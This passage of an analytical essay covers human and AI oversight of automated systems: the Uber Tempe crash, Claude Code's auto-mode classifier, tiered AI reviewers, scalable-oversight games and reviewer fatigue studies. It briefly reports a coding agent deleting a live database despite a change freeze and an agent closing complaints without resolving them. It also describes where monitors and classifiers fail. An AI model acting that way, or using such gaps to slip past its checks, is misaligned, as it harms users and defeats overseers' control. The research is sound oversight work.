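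The effect of adding reviewers is easier to measure than the effect of adding security at nuclear sites, because reviewers judge many cases a day and attacks on nuclear sites are extremely rare. A company could add known harmful commands to the ordinary queue, in a form that cannot run, and compare how many a single reviewer catches with how many two or three catch.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, meant to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment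 and weak supervision of operators. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) details the other safeguards Uber had limited or removed while it relied on her.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, the braking system would have avoided her. In the other three, it would have reduced the speed of impact to less than 10 mph, compared with about 39 mph in the actual crash.

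Uber had also restricted its own system's emergency braking. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the system then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond in these emergencies, but the system sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

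About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting two people in each test car. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave this task to the operator in the driver's seat after installing a tablet that made recording simpler, and the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The supervisors had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy in under a year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

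The restricted braking closely matches Sagan's overcompensation, because Uber accepted a car that would not brake hard in some emergencies on the grounds that a person could. The loss of the second operator fits in part. Sagan warned that safeguards encourage organisations to increase production, and Uber did increase its testing, but it justified removing the operator by citing a simpler tablet rather than a safer car. Volvo's braking fits least well. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands, but Uber solved both problems after the crash.

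Supporters of more layers can also cite this crash. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems and removing the second operator each took away safety redundancy. When Uber resumed testing, it restored both and added a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away. The NTSB believed that a second operator could have spotted the hazard and reminded the first of her duties. Sagan's model, however, predicts that each operator would watch less because the other was there. Nobody measured which effect was stronger in Uber's cars.

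The human layer could have worked, since the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. But a standard Volvo already had a driver, a collision warning and automatic braking for pedestrians. Uber gave the driver much less to do and replaced the Volvo's collision-avoidance system with one that was in some respects worse.

### Oversight as a reason to use a flawed system

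Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public agencies and identified two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, the promise of human oversight therefore gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them or defending their use. Sagan's overcompensation uses up the benefit of a working safeguard, but in Green's account the safeguard does little to begin with, so there is little benefit to offset the extra risk.

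The law can give a company a reason to add a person to a decision process whether or not that person improves the decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the European Union's data protection regulation, which generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similar effects on a person. A company can avoid the prohibition by adding meaningful human involvement. Courts do not always accept that a company has done so, and in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, they treated a process with a nominal human decision as automated.

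Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that case before going ahead. This seems right for untested oversight. The argument is weaker where tests have shown that a particular combination of people and software performs well, as in breast screening, because confidence in the oversight is then deserved. The argument also assumes that requiring oversight affects whether agencies adopt bad algorithms. If an agency would have used the same algorithm anyway, removing the reviewer would only let through any errors the reviewer would have caught.

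Chiodo and colleagues classify the ways in which arrangements with a human in the loop fail. They developed their five categories from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and then compared them with the research literature. They use "in the loop" broadly enough to include Uber's operator, and they find failures of every kind in the Tempe crash:

| Where the failure lies | Examples of the category | In the Uber crash |
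|---|---|---|
| Machine | Errors, unexpected inputs | The system failed to recognise the pedestrian |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power to intervene, unrealistic expectations | The operator had to stay ready to take over and got almost no warning |
| Interface between person and machine | Incomplete outputs, poor design or training | The set-up allowed her to watch a video |
| Person | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage | She was not paying attention |
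| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations | The law held her liable and not the company |

The middle three categories exist only because a person is involved. Adding a reviewer creates new ways to fail, because the workflow, the interface and the reviewer's weaknesses can each cause failures. The classification does not include frequencies, though, so it cannot show whether reviewers prevent more failures than they introduce.

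Chiodo and colleagues still favour giving people a larger role. Someone who can only stop or approve a finished result may not know how the machine reached it, whereas someone consulted at several points can examine the reasoning and correct it along the way. But each consultation is also another occasion for fatigue or bias, and a long series of exchanges can look like careful scrutiny even when the person's answers barely affect the result. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that people may trust the machine's output while its designers count on those same people to catch its errors, so that each group leaves safety to the other.

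The first International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts and published in January 2025, noted that keeping a person in the loop is impractical when decisions happen too quickly, as in chat services with millions of users, or when the person lacks the necessary expertise. The organisation then has to slow the system to a speed that a competent reviewer can follow, or protect people by some means other than having a person approve each decision.

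## The case for moving people from single approvals to setting limits

Slowing an AI system to the speed of its reviewers gives up much of the reason for using it, so supporters of the third position want people to set limits in advance, approve plans and judge the few cases where a mistake would be serious. Software would make the routine checks. At the coding company, the developer would see only unusual or dangerous commands instead of approving every one.

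The simplest argument is that AI systems make too many decisions for people to approve each one. Emre Kazim, co-founder of a company that sells software for governing AI, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that a single fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. At ten seconds each, reviewing one million transactions an hour would require nearly 2,800 people working at once. Kazim proposes that people define the rules and thresholds, and that a separate AI system monitor the one making the decisions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code, arguing that human effort should go to decisions, which are rare, rather than changes, which are many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact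 or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. It measures the variety of an agent's behaviour by its entropy, H(A), roughly the number of bits needed to specify what the agent does, and the variety of the overseer's responses by H(O). The behaviour that the overseer fails to account for, H(A | O), then satisfies

H(A | O) ≥ H(A) − H(O).

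If an agent can do 1,024 equally likely things (10 bits) and a person can tell only 8 kinds apart (3 bits), the person misses at least 7 bits of information about what the agent does. More agents and tools raise H(A), the entropy of the agents' actions, while human capacity stays the same. The paper goes too far in concluding from this that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially", because an overseer only has to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, which takes one bit. But the formula helps explain the appeal of limits, because an agent that cannot reach the customer database has fewer ways to do harm, and people have less to watch for.

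Cost matters as well as attention. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that run without review, c is the cost of reviewing one, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β reflects how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. When h is smaller than c, the cheapest share is (c − h)/(2βh), or 100% if that comes to more than 1. With β = 1.5, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is 30% of the cost of review, 8% if it is 80%, and none if the harm exceeds the cost. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has estimated these quantities in a real deployment.

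The formula also assumes that reviewers catch everything. If they miss a fraction m of the harm, the best share to leave unreviewed becomes (c − (1 − m)h)/(2βh). With a 30% miss rate, that share rises from 8% to 18% in the middle case. Poor reviewing therefore strengthens the case for reviewing less, although a company could also respond by improving its reviews.

Some users of coding agents have already moved in this direction. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from Anthropic's study of people who use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving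 actions to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interventions as small. Longer unattended runs also give users more to interrupt, so the higher rate does not show that experienced users catch a larger share of the mistakes.

### How auto mode replaces routine approvals

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a second AI model, called a classifier, judges actions in the user's place. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers can leave it running for longer. It supports the change with its own tests, in which the classifier stopped far more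 dangerous commands than people did.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation describe how an action passes through the system:

1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks a matching action whatever the user or the classifier would have decided, and an "ask" rule brings up a request for human approval.
2. Actions that are harmless or easy to reverse go ahead unchecked. The agent can read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project, because version control lets people review those edits later.
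3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags an action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. A blocked action returns to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. If the program is running with no user to ask, it stops.

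The second pass reviews only the actions the first pass would block, so an action goes ahead if either pass approves it. As Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts for this rule, wrongly blocked actions in Anthropic's traffic fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, but more dangerous actions got through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive justification could not influence the classifier's decision. But this also means that when the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

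Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* uses the term "hard deny" for rules against actions the classifier should never approve. The built-in one covers sending private code or secrets outside the company, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. "Soft deny" rules cover actions such as releasing software to a live system, but a listed exception or an explicit instruction overrides them. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks for that exact operation, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

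People write these limits in ordinary sentences. The manager might list the code repositories, storage and internal websites that the company trusts, since the classifier trusts only the project's own folder and repository by default. He can also require human approval every time an agent sends code to the shared repository. But developers can add personal exceptions that override the company's soft rules, so a firm limit has to be a "deny" rule in the centrally managed settings. A limit that a developer only types into the conversation can disappear when the software shortens a long session.

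The developer can still make the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code but cannot edit it until the user accepts a plan. Users reject plans far more often than they reject single actions. Anthropic, which sells the agent, recommends auto mode for routine work but advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

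### Choosing the placement by the stakes

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, separates three roles that discussions of oversight often treat as one. An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor watches the system work within set limits, can veto or halt it, and audits a sample of its actions. An accountable owner decides what the system is for, which actions may run without approval and how much risk to accept, and answers for the results. In the coding company, these are roughly the developer, the team lead and the manager. Ghanem adds that the owner must be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, so a manager who also ran the agents would not qualify.

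*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) similarly divides oversight into intervention, supervision and governance, for AI that writes medication instructions for patients. Reviewers check the instructions that automatic tests cannot clear, while supervisors watch escalation rates and patterns of failure and adjust the thresholds.

Ghanem assigns each kind of action the highest level of autonomy it may have, using five properties: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. The examples come from software security:

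| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System acts alone | Little harm, quick to undo, good independent check, little exposure to attackers | Ranking security alerts |
| System acts within limits, a person can veto | Can be undone or checked, with no time for review; or only one of the conditions above fails | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
| Person approves each action | Serious or irreversible harm, with time for review | Changing the code that handles logins |
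| System advises, person acts | No good check, and either serious harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| People always decide | The action changes the purpose, the limits or the models themselves | Replacing the model that detects intrusions |

Reversibility matters most in this scheme, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. Ghanem cites a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving recovery and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The user had already given the right instruction, but the arrangement lacked a limit that held when the agent did not follow it.

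Ghanem proposes the scheme for software security and reports no experiment. The owner sets the thresholds for "serious" and "quick", so two companies could apply the same table and reach opposite answers. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) presents a similar idea, sorting the work of coding agents into three tiers. In the highest tier, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code and authorises the result before release. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves the release. In the lowest, a person hears only about exceptions. The paper calls its middle tier "human-over-the-loop", although a person who must approve each release would normally be described as "in the loop".

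### AI reviewers in a hospital hierarchy

People can also delegate checking to several layers of AI. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system modelled on a hospital, where a nurse passes a difficult case to a physician, who passes it to a specialist. One AI model selects the medical roles that a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each AI agent then gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. Any one agent can propose escalation, but the next tier can decline it and return the case with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

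The system can also call in a human clinician. Many of these requests come from agents that are highly confident but judge the risk to be high or critical, so a case can reach a person because of its stakes.

Kim and colleagues compared the system with single models and with other groups of models on five tests of medical safety, and it did best on four. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On triage, the choice of which patients to treat first, it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. Its leads on the other tests were much smaller. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, a larger gain than the AI tiers achieved alone. These results come from test questions, not patients, but they support keeping experts for selected cases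 more than they support doing without them.

Removing the first tier reduced safety the most, and removing the top tier reduced it the least. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest models there worked noticeably worse. This makes sense because a case that the first tier wrongly classifies as safe may never reach the higher tiers.

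Some later designs do not follow that advice. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends cheap models for sorting cases, mid-priced ones for a first search for discrepancies, top models for ambiguous or risky cases, and people only for cases that remain unresolved or have high stakes. This is meant to protect reviewers from a flood of false alarms. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the plan is risky unless the early tiers lean towards raising an alarm, as the first pass in auto mode does. *ClinGuard* (2026) instead uses fixed rules, which behave the same way at every hospital. It is a proof of concept built on stored patient records and makes no claim to improve safety or reduce workload.

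Extra tiers also need new information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each AI judge receives only what the judge below passes on, no later judge has more detailed information than an earlier one. A second judge may reason better about the same text, but it cannot discover a drug allergy that the text leaves out, so at least one layer has to check the patient's record directly.

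### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Researchers propose nested oversight as a way for people to control AI systems far more capable than themselves. A trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled each step as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating at the game is G and the system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

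1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each side has a 50% chance of winning when their ratings are equal, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Every step in the chain must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

An example shows why intermediate steps can help. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 500 points when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point of skill at the game. The system to be overseen is 800 points more able than the first overseer, so it leads by 300 at the game, and one direct step succeeds 15% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, the overseer leads by 300 every time and wins 85% of the games. The whole sequence then succeeds in

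0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52, or 52% of cases.

Ten steps would lower this to about 43%. If the game favours the system at equal ability, a single step is best, but the odds are still poor.

Engels and colleagues estimated these ratings by having language models play four games. In Mafia, the overseers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that the other model has hidden in a program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. For a system 400 points more able than the first overseer, the best number of steps gave these estimated rates of success:

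| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would win half the debates, so even the best result is close to chance, and the rates fall further for stronger systems. The nested figures are also extrapolated from single games and assume that the steps are independent. In practice, a system that gets past one overseer becomes the overseer at the next step, which could make later failures more likely. On the other hand, the models acted out deception only because the researchers told them to, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The results are evidence against assuming that a company could keep adding AI overseers as its systems become more capable, but not against using an AI model to check routine commands within human limits.

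### Late discoveries and missing rules

Someone who reviews overall results learns of individual harm late. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. Misleading text on a supplier's web page causes it to ignore a rival's quotes, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could total 2 million rupees.

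Tighter limits and more frequent reviews reduce the exposure. If the same agent could spend only 10,000 rupees an order and somebody reviewed its orders daily, an even flow of one or two orders a day would put at most 20,000 rupees at risk before a person looked. The reviewer would not have to read everything, because an agent that misreads a page tends to repeat the mistake. If each order had a 5% chance of inspection, the chance of inspecting at least one of the forty would be

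1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

This reply works for purchases, where the loss from each error is small. It is less convincing when a patient has already received the wrong dose, and sampling can easily miss a mistake that happens only once. Supporters of the third position can answer that a person should approve each of these decisions, which is why they let the stakes determine where human oversight is placed.

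Reviewing an agent's proposals together can also uncover harm that individual approvals hide. Darapaneni and colleagues created an artificial log for a loan-servicing agent, with a person reviewing about 300 of its proposals a day. The agent proposed measures such as account freezes 6 percentage points more often for borrowers it had inferred to be women than for other borrowers with the same risk. A reviewer looking at one proposal at a time would be unlikely to notice the difference. The researchers planted this bias, so the exercise shows that an audit can detect such a pattern but is not evidence that real agents have it.

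Rules also have gaps. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may technically comply by closing them without solving anything. One way to handle this is to forbid whatever hasn't been explicitly allowed. Auto mode treats outside destinations as untrusted until somebody lists them, so nobody has to think of every website where an agent might send private code. Limits on what an agent can reach similarly don't require anyone to predict each failure. An access rule protects the live database whether the agent misunderstood the task, misread a name or ignored an instruction.

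Neither kind of limit helps when a permitted action causes the harm. If the coding agent enters the wrong tax rate while repairing the billing software, auto mode allows the change without running the classifier because it is an ordinary edit to a project file. A software test might catch the error if somebody wrote one for tax rates. Ghanem points out that checking work against a specification cannot reveal a fault in the specification itself. Only the owner can decide what the rule should have been, and the owner has to hear about the case to do so.

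### One checker for everyone

Thousands of developers approving commands make different mistakes at different times, but if they all use auto mode, they rely on the same classifier. If the classifier misjudges one type of command, it could let that command through at every company that has not written its own rule against it. This would be a common-cause failure on a scale that no single careless developer could produce. Another risk is that the classifier and the agent may share a model and therefore have the same blind spots.

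Supporters can reply that a shared checker is easier to repair. Anthropic can correct the classifier once for all its users, which is faster than retraining thousands of developers. Anthropic says it can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and turning auto mode off returns approvals to developers who may have lost the habit of reading them. Many developers can also miss the same problem if most of them approve by reflex.

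Ghanem proposes combining different kinds of checks and keeping the power to halt the system outside the models being checked. Software tools such as program analysers do not share a language model's tendencies, though they catch only the faults they are designed to find. The coding company could use the classifier to check routine commands, require the developer's approval for changes to live systems, and block every agent from the payment system with an access rule that works even when the classifier is wrong.

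## Do reviewers keep checking?

Researchers worried about inattentive supervisors long before anyone reviewed a coding agent's work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate as much as they can because they regard people as unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

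In laboratory studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy figures into a log without taking them in.

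Taking over is difficult because operators lose manual skills they don't use and forget knowledge they seldom need. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants worked as well as they did because their supervisors had once run them manually, which later generations would not have done.

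The half-hour limit applies most directly to the team lead, who watches a screen full of agents that seldom go wrong. The developer has a different difficulty, because requests arrive every few minutes or seconds and nearly all of them deserve the same answer.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic tested the developer's situation before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being assessed. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

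Just 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
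| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed probably also looked less dangerous to people. If a company had used both layers and its staff had behaved like the testers, 10.4% of dangerous commands would have gotten through, down from 11.0% with the classifier alone. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, the share would have been 9.5%.

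The testers also got worse over a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Some of it could reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. But fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of them were not checking closely then either.

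The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. A developer whose own billing records were at stake would probably look harder. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison, and it used a single vendor. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 13.6%, but weaker reasons to distrust the ranking, because developers would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier.

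Anthropic's data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone does not show inattention, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but a developer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the high rejection rate does not show that people notice dangerous steps.

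The settings users choose are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed everything run through a language such as Python, which gives an agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The developers in these sessions had arranged to receive few or no requests, rather than growing careless about answering them.

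Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands manually may do different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged. It therefore adds only slight support to the experiment's findings.

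### Adding a second reviewer

An organisation with an inattentive reviewer may be tempted to add another. At the testers' miss rate, two people who judged independently would still miss

0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.75, or 75% of dangerous commands,

and it would take sixteen of them to match the classifier. Even this assumes that people work as hard with a colleague as they do alone. Sagan's model of shirking guards predicted that they would not. Psychologists call such shirking social loafing, and several experiments have measured it in people who monitor machines.

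*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. In the first experiment, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students who had never had one missed 0.2. The aid improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to about 89. It caused errors mainly where it failed, because the students had stopped watching for events themselves.

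A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference between them. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six events that the aid failed to announce and obeyed 3.25 of six false instructions, although the experimenters had told them that their gauges were always right. The design made the task harder for the pairs, because one member pressed all the buttons while the other also had to solve multiplication problems. A related NASA simulation found the same kinds of error in two-person crews of pilots, but it did not test pilots working alone.

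Skitka also investigated whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine had failed, and learned how reliable each source was. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check their gauges before acting. If that is right, giving reviewers a reason to look matters more than improving their judgement of what they see.

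These experiments did not record how often each person checked. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured this with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Over 48 minutes, an automated system made 144 decisions, which participants could verify by opening the underlying readings while they also did two other tasks. Those who were solely responsible fully checked 112 decisions on average, compared with 85 for those who believed they shared the job with a partner.

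Two partners together covered 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If each had worked as hard as a solo participant and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the expected benefit. Solo participants checked slightly more as time passed and partners slightly less, so most of the pairs' advantage disappeared after the first eight minutes.

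*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that counted the failures people found. When partners expected only the team to be evaluated, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as people working alone, and the pair together did better than either could alone.

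The 25% loss bears on the earlier dispute over how many guards are too many. Bunn considered it plausible that each added guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, but having a partner multiplied checking by about 0.75 in 2016 and detection by 0.75 in 2018. If each added guard had that larger effect, guards who are 75% effective alone would stop 81% of attacks in pairs, 81% in threes and 78% in fours. Applying the figure to more than two people is guesswork, since a third person may affect the others less than the second did. Still, a company that does not track who checked what has little reason to expect a third reviewer to help much.

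Reviewers in a company often work one after another. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with people checking the quality of chemical products. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later paper by Cymek and colleagues, people in second position in that study learned that the first checker made almost no errors. They checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A team lead who knows that the developer is careful has the same reason to check less.

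*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first checker with a robot and analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the faults. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session and then left out five faults. On average, students with the robot found 3.3 of these five, and students working alone found 4.2.

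The students who worked with the robot uncovered as much of each picture as the others, spent as long on it, and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that these students kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company could not detect the problem by timing its reviewers. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test and nobody measured the students' mental effort directly.

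### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

These experiments lasted a couple of hours at most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage builds up over longer periods.

The argument starts with workload. A developer who uses a coding agent must supervise it while trying to finish a job. The agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them, so the developer takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to exercise the developer's programming skill and critical judgement. As agents improve, they take on harder tasks, and the developer has to judge more difficult work with less practice. Careless approvals may also become training data for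 later models.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a person reads a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow its plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Their argument is persuasive about people who try to follow every step, but less so about developers who change their method, for example by putting more effort into the plan and the finished code.

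The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of the evidence for harm concerns people who hand a task to AI. For example, an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Supervising an agent is a different activity, though it may have similar effects. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, because tired testers might have recovered after a break. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many planted errors they caught with and without regular practice.

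### The price of vigilance

Even a rested, skilled reviewer may stop checking because checking rarely turns up an error. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives a more general version.

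In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. A reviewer who makes effort e catches the error with probability q(e), and the effort costs the reviewer c(e). The final result is therefore correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose the company pays an amount R for each correct result. A little more effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so a reviewer who cares about money and effort will stop where the expected gain in pay equals the extra cost:

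R · p · q′(e) = c′(e).

Yin and colleagues illustrate the model with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives e = Rp. A company that wants its reviewer to catch 80% of errors must then pay R = 0.8/p per correct result. This is 8 units if the AI errs one time in ten, 80 if one in a hundred, and 800 if one in a thousand. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 units in every case, and nearly all the money goes on results that would have been correct anyway.

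Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on the accuracy of results, the payment needed to keep reviewers checking grows without limit as p approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than 1/p. The result covers rules that use random spot checks or comparisons between reviewers. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. A large fine for each missed error might restore the incentive to check at a lower average wage, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

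According to Wharton, a company in this position may sensibly delay adopting a better AI system, rely on the system alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It can also look for a system with predictable weaknesses. If reviewers know that an agent handles routine code well but often mishandles database changes, they can focus on those changes, where p is high and checking is worthwhile.

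The model probably overstates how mercenary reviewers are. The partners in Cymek's 2018 experiments worked harder when they expected individual feedback, which suggests that people also care about how their work looks to others. But the model does explain why telling reviewers to stay alert may have little effect when everything else about the job rewards quick approval.

### Evidence for the remedies

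Individual feedback has the best experimental support. At the coding company, the manager could tell the developer and the team lead separately what each had missed. Loafing disappeared when Cymek's participants merely expected such feedback, although the experiments do not show whether the effect would last for months. However, somebody must know which approvals were wrong, and if harmful commands are rare, there may be nothing to report for weeks.

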